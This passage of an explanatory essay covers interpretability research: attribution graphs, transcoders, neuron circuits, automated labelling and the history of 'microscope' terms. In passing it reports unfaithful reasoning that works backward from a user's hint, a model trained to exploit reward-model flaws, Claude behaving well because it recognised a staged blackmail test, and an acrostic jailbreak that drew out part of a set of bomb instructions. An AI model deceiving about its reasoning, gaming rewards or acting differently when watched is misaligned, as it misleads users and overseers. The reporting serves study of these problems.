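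Grouping also makes up for a weakness of transcoders, which often split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Adding features to a transcoder improves its reconstruction but splits concepts even further, which creates more work for the person reading the graph.

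Grouping depends heavily on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method produced all the groups their explanations required. They did not measure whether their groups were sensible, and left readers to decide.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and description of nodes. It records which words in the prompt activate each node and which next words the node supports, then groups nodes with similar records. Language models write descriptions of each group, and the system scores each description by how well a model can use it to predict the recorded values. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human descriptions did (average correlations of 0.81 and 0.65). The two were about equally good at predicting what activates a group (0.77 and 0.78). A person still has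 to choose the number of groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the manual work.

### Replacing Texas with California

The finished graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

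The researchers also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represent California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The invented graph shows why this is a good test. Suppose the California feature adds 3 to the score for "Sacramento", as the Texas feature did for "Austin", and the "capital" feature adds 3 to every state capital. After the swap, "Austin" still gets 3 from "capital", 1 from the direct path and 1 from the error term, for a total of 5. "Sacramento" gets 3 + 3 = 6 and becomes the top answer. If the model had relied only on memory, the direct path might have contributed 4 and the Texas feature nothing. "Austin" would then have kept its score of 8, and the swap would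 not have changed the answer.

This is the kind of intervention Hacking described, and the changed answer is good evidence that the Texas step is real. The weakening of the Texas features after the researchers suppressed Dallas is much weaker evidence. The experiment uses the same decoders, encoders and fixed attention patterns as the graph, so it nearly always confirms a direct effect of one feature on another. It could more easily have contradicted what the graph predicts about later effects, especially those on the final answer.

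The changes also had to be large. Setting features to zero often did too little, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Some swaps that inserted features for something other than a US state needed especially strong activations. Ameisen and colleagues think the groups capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why modest changes are often not enough. But large changes are weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary prompts.

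### Simpler transcoders and open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version of the method for open-weight models. The program, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the graph, displays it and lets users test it by changing features. It first used per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer. With these transcoders, each edge weight involves just one decoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains for models that process images as well as text. Researchers can also train the transcoder for each layer separately, which needs much less memory.

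In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters. They also traced a Dallas prompt in a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. As in Claude, they found both a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so this result is not specific to Anthropic's model or its choice of transcoder.

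Attempts to improve the transcoders had mixed results. Adding a linear connection from an MLP's input to its output made the reconstruction more accurate but in most cases lowered the replacement score on GPT-2. In another experiment, the reviewers trained the complete substitute to match the original model's predictions. The difference between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A substitute that matches the model's predictions more closely therefore does not necessarily produce a more complete graph.

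The method can also work outside language. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. As the image takes shape, influence in these graphs shifts from the part of the model that handles the text prompt to the part that handles the image.

### Graphs that include attention

For some prompts, the fixed attention patterns hide the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention selected that word.

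Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer this question. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each of which gives earlier positions a score and draws more information from those with higher scores. The score depends on the features at the current position, called the query, and those at the earlier position, called the key. Apart from constant and error terms, the researchers can write it as a sum over pairs of features:

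score = sum over pairs of (query feature × key feature × weight of the pair)

If a query feature has a value of 2, a key feature has a value of 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

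Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which attention heads carried each edge. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders on the running list after every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This puts the real MLPs back between the features, so the edges through them are no longer linear and may be accurate only very close to the original prompt. The new graphs explain more about attention but describe the MLPs less exactly.

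Even when attribution graphs include attention, they explain the attention scores better than they explain the final attention pattern. Attention is divided among positions, so one word may receive it because something lowered another word's score. The calculation includes these negative effects, but researchers have to look for them by hand.

Another approach also trains a substitute for attention. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried these but found that errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that uses LORSA, a different trained substitute for attention, and also traces the query and key features.

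An attention head may play different roles on different prompts. HeadVis, a viewer that Anthropic presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026, therefore shows how a head behaves across a broad range of text.

### Graphs made of plain neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary neurons did much worse than transcoder features, but they had selected the neurons by how active they were. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair comparison would select neurons by their influence on the answer, and they developed a way to do this.

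They run the original model but treat its nonlinear steps as constant multipliers when they trace influence backwards, including the steps inside the MLP neurons. For each neuron they calculate:

influence = activation × rate at which the answer's score changes with the activation

This needs no transcoder, so there is nothing to train in advance and no reconstruction error. It is still an approximation, because the neurons' real responses are not linear.

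To find out how many neurons matter, Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept the most influential neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier studies had made neurons look worse by examining the MLP's output, where the model has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller with the first attribution method that Arora and colleagues tried.

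This is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be small, at least for simple grammatical tasks. The comparison used sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, so it does not directly test neuron circuits against Anthropic's method.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups similar to those in Claude, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the group for the word "state" did not alter the top answer, but each of the other groups had an effect that matched its supposed role.

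A small circuit can still be hard to read. One of the neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons.

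## What attribution graphs have shown and what they miss

People could have guessed the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin without looking inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised by some of the other graphs they drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write most of the line without preparing for the rhyme, and only at the end choose a word that both rhymed and made sense.

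The graph for "rabbit" contradicted this. Many of the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features on "it" at the end of the first line activated features for similar-sounding words, which in turn activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped to produce the last word. They also affected the middle of the line. In a graph for "like", they helped activate features that are active before comparisons, which gave the model a way to reach "rabbit".

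When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The same changes had no effect at other positions. A feature that only made the word "green" more likely would probably have worked later in the line too, so this is good evidence that the model stores a possible ending at the line break.

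In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". An inserted ending can therefore usually control a line, but this test doesn't measure how often the model chooses an ending in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

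"Planning" has a limited meaning here. Birardi and Paulo (2026) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a later study of rhymes by Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for it. The model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must affect what the model writes. The "rabbit" example meets both conditions.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "36+59=" without writing out any steps. The graph showed that it does this with two groups of features working in parallel, a different method from memorizing the answer or adding the digits and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

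One group of features estimates the size of 36 + 59. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other group works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

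The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. The model needs such entries because of the way a feature combines its inputs. Each of the two numbers makes its own contribution, and the feature is active if the total exceeds a threshold. If f(a, b) is the total for the numbers a and b, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for both pairs on the left and below it for both pairs on the right, which is impossible if the two sides are equal. The model therefore has to recognize particular pairs first and combine them in a later step.

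When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments support the division into size and last digit, but the researchers could not predict exactly which wrong digit would appear.

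The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to predict the year. The volume appeared 36 years after 1959, so the calculation again adds numbers ending in 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described carrying the 1. The model had learned from text written by people how to explain addition, but it had developed its own way of doing the calculation.

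### Shared features in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in three languages. In each case, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Separate features represented the language and helped select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

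The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer. The synonym features needed six times their usual activation, so that swap is weaker evidence about how the model handles an ordinary prompt.

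To see whether this sharing was widespread, they ran paragraphs on many subjects through the model, along with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of texts, they calculated:

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

If two texts each activate 100 features and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between translations was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

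Anthropic describes features shared across languages as a sign of a universal "language of thought". The evidence supports shared concepts, but English seems to be the default, since the features for largeness had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. The features for opposites act partly by changing the model's attention patterns, an important step that the graphs miss.

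### Working backwards from a hint

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer.

In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it had instead worked backward from the user's answer, using the 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to arrive at 0.8.

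Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model used the square root of 64 and got the right answer regardless of the hint.

Without a hint, the model sometimes wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one, so this is weaker evidence than the backward path from the hint. Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they might find when they chose these problems. The graph for the problem with a hint does not explain why the model attended to the hint.

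### Invented answers and a hidden goal

The researchers also studied hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. They were surprised to find that features for being unable to answer are active by default when someone asks Claude a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default ones. The invented name "Michael Batkin" does not, so the model declines to answer when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin played chess. A similar mistake can happen without intervention if a name is familiar to the model but the model has little other information about the person.

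They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. One feature represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts when they removed the conversation format. The model often added an unwanted verse about its own poem, because its training data included claims that reward models score such verses highly. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

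This demonstration is useful, but the researchers already knew what the goal was. The features also explained some behaviour better than others. When the model recommended adding chocolate to soup, most of the influence came from a direct tendency to mention chocolate in recipes.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample. They could not get a good explanation from the remaining graphs, though those graphs were not necessarily wrong. An explanation they found satisfying could still be incorrect.

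Anthropic says that even for short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work, and a modern model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

Some of the failures occur because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. In one multiple-choice question, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that information about the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. Graphs also normally include only active features, but to explain why a model invents an answer, researchers need to know what switched off the features that represent being unable to answer. They found these features by comparing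 prompts about Jordan and Batkin, but to do so they already had to suspect what they were looking for.

Labels can also be wrong. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers first thought that the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they had tested the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature about, say, harmful requests can't be tested this way, because nobody can list every possible input.

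For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. An audit that found no hidden goal would be only modest evidence that none existed, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss one.

### How often an intervention has the predicted effect

Hacking's intervention test requires more than a few well-chosen examples. Anthropic's researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed each feature one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

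The predictions become less reliable across more layers. The researchers made the same changes in an 18-layer model and in the local replacement model that the graphs describe. One layer later, the two models' responses were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. Many of the interesting claims, such as the one about rhymes, involve effects that pass through several steps, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

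Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger test on a small version of Google's Gemma 2. Each prompt required two steps, like the one about Dallas. To change an answer from Austin to Sacramento, for instance, they suppressed features with labels related to Dallas, Texas or Austin and strengthened the corresponding features for California. They then repeated the experiment with the same number of random features from each layer.

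| What the prompt asks for | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels clearly identify something the model uses. But the success rates vary widely, and they are close to a best case, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features and several strengths for each pair and counted the best result. They did the same for the random features.

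In three of the four subjects, random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled ones did. An experiment that only makes an answer less likely is therefore weak evidence, since many kinds of disruption can do that. Changing "rabbit" to "habit" or "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because random damage would rarely produce those specific answers.

### Whether different methods find the same features

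The other test is whether independent methods reveal the same structure. Individual features often fail it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features were the same.

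Heap and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to Birardi and Paulo, they found that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for features from a trained network and features from an untrained one with random weights. A feature with a clear label is therefore not necessarily evidence of something the network learned.

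Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features it uses. This view is reasonable for attribution graphs too. Two transcoders might divide the concept of Texas into different narrow features, but researchers group these before they interpret the graph. The group could be real even if its members depend on the transcoder.

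The doubt about random networks applies more to labels than to interventions. A network with random weights cannot name the capital of Texas, so swapping its features could not make it answer correctly for California. Birardi and Paulo designed their comparison with random features partly to address this problem, by testing whether the labels matter for the answer, not just whether they sound sensible.

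Researchers have found the broad structure of the Dallas example with several methods. Birardi and Paulo found the Texas step in Gemma 2 with a cross-layer transcoder, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found it with transcoders that each cover a single layer. These two methods make similar assumptions. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama without a transcoder are therefore more independent support, although they come from a different model.

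The account of addition also has independent support. Nikankin and colleagues had already examined individual neurons in other language models and found that the models add by combining many simple rules, each of which narrows down the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead studied how models represent numbers, and found separate information about a number's size and about its remainder after division by 10 and other numbers. Both results make it unlikely that the two routes are just a product of Anthropic's transcoder, though neither proves that Claude's features are the best way to divide up the calculation.

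### Free tools and automatic labels

Most of these outside tests became possible after Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of its fellowship programme, wrote the software, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The team had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and features shared across languages in small models from Google and Meta. It also published unanalysed graphs and invited others to look for circuits in them.

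Anyone could now produce a graph, but a person still typically needed an hour or two to read it. In a revised version of a November 2025 paper, Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping of features with a method called probe prompting. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. The program records where each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to assign it a role. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

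The program sorted 458 features of the Dallas graph into eight groups, while a human annotator had sorted 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the answers for 49 other states to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states using the program's groups for Austin and 38 using the annotator's, a difference too small to show that either is better. They never succeeded using random features. The program's rules depend on lists of English words, and Birardi and Paulo tested them only on two-step factual questions.

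*ADAG*, from April 2026, also groups and describes the parts of a graph without a person interpreting them. Arora and colleagues used it to divide the neurons from a set of questions about state capitals into 64 groups. Removing the group for Dallas and Texas reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent. Removing most other groups had little effect on the answer.

Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 3 to 61 cents per graph. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It missed relevant features in two of the other three cases, and in the third the pruned graph contained none.

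They also tested whether another language model could use a group's description to pick out one of its features from ten candidates. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time for human groups and 80.8 per cent for automatic groups of similar size, while guessing would score 10 per cent. The test measures how clear the groups are to a language model, which may favour groups that a language model made, and not whether the groups explain the answer. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure.

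Automatic labels let researchers find circuits they had not thought to look for. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, used a language model to select 10, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to name a river. Patel and colleagues interpret this as planning. It could also be a simple association, since many rivers have a "North Fork", and the researchers report no intervention that would distinguish the two explanations.

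### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in longer texts

The hint about the cosine produced one unfaithful explanation that people could trace by hand. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such explanations automatically in Llama 3.1 8B.

Tracing every word of a long chain of thought would take too much memory, so the program selects a few tokens from each sentence that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. It traces a small circuit from these tokens, and a trained network condenses the circuit into a list of numbers. The program makes a second list from the model's activations as it processes the whole sentence. It then compares the two series of lists, including how the sentences relate to one another, and classifies the reasoning as unfaithful if the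 mismatch is large enough.

| Subject of the questions | Accuracy with circuits | Accuracy of a language model that reads only the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| Common false beliefs | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% |

The circuits add useful information, but the program still misclassifies between about a fifth and a third of the texts. People labeled its training texts using visible signs of unfaithfulness, so it may have learned to recognize those signs instead of the model's actual reasoning. A program trained on one subject also worked poorly on another when either subject was mathematics. The program produces only a score, so someone who wants to know how the model actually reached its answer still has to read a graph.

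### Other ways to study a model's internals

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone. They doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to understand models, and thought they would probably publish significantly different methods later.

As an alternative to tracing and labelling circuits, Arora and colleagues mention training a language model to translate another model's activations directly into ordinary text. Some researchers have also turned to more immediate goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his team's change and recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

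The main argument for tools like attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Once researchers have a hypothesis about a model, they may be able to test it with simpler tools. Lindsey and colleagues expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the harder step, especially as models become more capable.

An attribution graph takes hours to read and explains one word, so it is poorly suited to monitoring a system in constant use. A written description of the model's activations is much quicker to read, but harder to check. With a graph, researchers can change the particular features and connections it identifies and see whether the answer changes as predicted. They may not be able to test a written description this way, and the model that wrote it could be wrong, as Claude was about how it adds. Researchers could still use attribution graphs to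 investigate individual cases that a monitor has flagged.

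## How the three uses are confused and what each kind of evidence supports

OpenAI's website, Anthropic's method and the microscope AI proposal have almost the same name, so people can easily credit one with what another has achieved.

### One name for two instruments

In its April 2020 report, Synced repeatedly shortened the name of the OpenAI Microscope website to "AI Microscope". The shorter name may have arisen because Synced sometimes wrote the company's name as "Open AI", with a space. The Decoder used the same short name in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, an article about the CLIP study. In April 2025, *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025) gave nearly the same name to Anthropic's method. The Decoder also used "AI microscope" for Anthropic's work in its July 2026 article *Claude's hidden inner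 monologue is now readable*.

In these articles, the writers use the same name for two projects without confusing them. But anyone who searches for "AI microscope" will find both a catalogue of vision neurons and a method for tracing language models, neither of which is microscope AI.

The descriptions are sometimes less careful. Waters quotes Anthropic as saying "we're dissecting artificial neurons". That wording isn't in Anthropic's March 2025 post. It would suit OpenAI's website better, because Anthropic's method replaces most of the neurons with learned features. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* correctly explains that the researchers trace pathways "instead of probing neurons".

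### Two texts that misuse the term microscope AI

Clear cases of someone citing one sense of the metaphor as another are rare. One is *Using GPT-N to Solve Interpretability of Neural Networks*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum. It proposes training networks that divide into separate modules, then having a language model describe each module in ordinary words. As evidence that this could work, it claims that "Microscope AI has had some success in interpreting large NN's" (neural networks).

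Microscope AI is a plan for using networks that people can already interpret, so it did not produce the successes in interpreting them. Those came from feature visualization and the study of circuits. One reader asked whether the post meant OpenAI Microscope, and another suspected that it did. The reply was that it meant "the linked proposal". A third reader objected that microscope AI is about "how to use transparency, not how to achieve transparency". By then a fourth had picked up the mistake and doubted that microscope AI would work outside image recognition. That doubt is reasonable for OpenAI's website, but the proposal was never limited to images.

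The other case is a comment under davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft plan for building advanced AI safely. The comment defines microscope AI "as it is typically conceived" as examining an AI for problems before deploying it. That is auditing, which Olah lists as a separate use of interpretability. Auditors study a model so that people can use it, but microscope AI was meant to make using the model unnecessary.

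The same comment then suggests two alternatives. In one, a program proves a property of the entire network, so nobody has to understand the network or the proof. In the other, people keep only the part of a model's knowledge that they can understand, and act on that. The second alternative is very close to the original microscope AI proposal. The comment therefore uses the name "microscope AI" for something else and presents a version of the original proposal as new.

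Both cases come from informal online discussions. *DeepDecipher* (2023), a paper about a tool for studying language model neurons, correctly describes OpenAI Microscope as a visualization tool for eight vision models and names it as the inspiration for Neuroscope. The description mentions only the examples that activate a neuron most and leaves out the optimized images, but it doesn't confuse the website with the proposal.

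### The same people and a shared premise

The names are similar partly because the same small group of people worked on all three projects.

| | Microscope AI | OpenAI Microscope | Anthropic's AI microscope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chris Olah | Held the views that Hubinger wrote up | Contributor | Took part in the research |
| Shan Carter | Influenced the idea | Main contributor | Took part in the research |
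| Nick Cammarata | Coined the term | Contributor | – |
| Evan Hubinger | Described the idea in print | – | – |

Their later work has mixed the senses further. Cammarata moved to Goodfire, whose study of the Alzheimer's classifier has aims close to those of microscope AI. Hubinger co-wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on a method for translating a model's activations into text, which has so far been used mainly for auditing.

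All three projects also assume that people can read a network's internals, but they differ in what people hope to gain by it. In its 2025 post, Anthropic says that interpretability helps developers check Claude and has also been useful in medical imaging and genomics, where taking apart a scientific model "can reveal new insight about the science". Microscope AI was supposed to provide this kind of knowledge. However, Anthropic doesn't suggest that people stop using the models' outputs, which was the part of the microscope AI proposal meant to make AI safer.

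### Learning about a model or about the world

The Dallas graph is good evidence of how Claude finds the capital of Texas, but people don't learn any new geography from it. The researchers could recognize the Texas step because they already knew which state Dallas is in. In the AlphaZero study, grandmasters did learn ideas that were at least partly new to them. But those ideas give almost no information about whether a model is safe to deploy, because a model can contain a true and useful concept and also have a goal its developers would reject.

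Evidence about safety is different because it helps people judge how a model will behave. In 2026 Anthropic released the Jacobian Lens, a method that shows which words are active inside Claude even when it doesn't write them. According to The Decoder, words such as "fake" and "fictional" became active while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a staged test of whether it would blackmail someone. When the researchers disabled these signals, the model tried to blackmail its supervisor in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognizing the test, so a pass was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. This finding matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model, though it adds nothing to what people know about blackmail.

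### What a complete catalogue leaves out

A catalogue with an entry for every neuron can be mistaken for an explanation of the whole network. Bills and colleagues published an explanation for every neuron in the largest version of GPT-2, but most of these explained little, and OpenAI itself called them imperfect. The Decoder reports that about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

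Better labels may now be possible. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata published an essay arguing that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. His 2023 project had made sense of only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons. Using newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives a preliminary estimate of nearly 90 per cent, counting each neuron's "poles", apparently its positive and negative responses, separately.

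Cammarata also reinterprets the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If he is right, he, Olah and their colleagues were wrong in 2020 to conclude that its responses had nothing in common. The wider range of examples supports him, although a V-shape less obviously explains the neuron's response to cat legs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the technical paper is still to come.

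Even perfect labels would explain the network only if its behaviour followed from what each neuron does separately. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with something that represents socks. GPT-2's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. When OpenAI released Microscope, it similarly attributed the abilities of neural networks to interactions among thousands of neurons.

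Olah's team at OpenAI had a good test for this problem, which they called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The catalogue entries for dog and cat neurons might look the same as before, because the network still correctly classifies pictures of either animal alone.

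### Why tracing one answer doesn't replace an agent

An attribution graph starts from an answer the model has already produced. Using powerful models without the risks of agents would require people to get what they need from a model's internals instead of from its answers and actions, so Anthropic's graphs are not evidence that this is possible.

In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers studied a trick prompt that asked Claude to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and then explain how to make what they spelled. Claude began giving bomb instructions and refused only after finishing a sentence. The researchers found that features for correct grammar and consistency had led it to complete the sentence. This finding helps developers fix the model, but it doesn't give users another way to get the help they wanted from Claude.

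Reading the graphs also takes too long to supervise an agent as it works. A person typically needs at least an hour to read the graph for one token, so a 500-token answer would take at least 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. IBM's article nonetheless describes researchers as "watching these processes unfold in real time". Automatic labels considerably reduce the work of reading a graph, but the researchers would still be studying an agent rather than replacing it.

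### If microscope AI fails as a strategy

Companies have built agents, and few people now expect microscopes to replace them. This would count against interpretability as a whole only if replacing agents were its main purpose. That was never Olah's main purpose, since he was mostly betting on the other three uses on his list.

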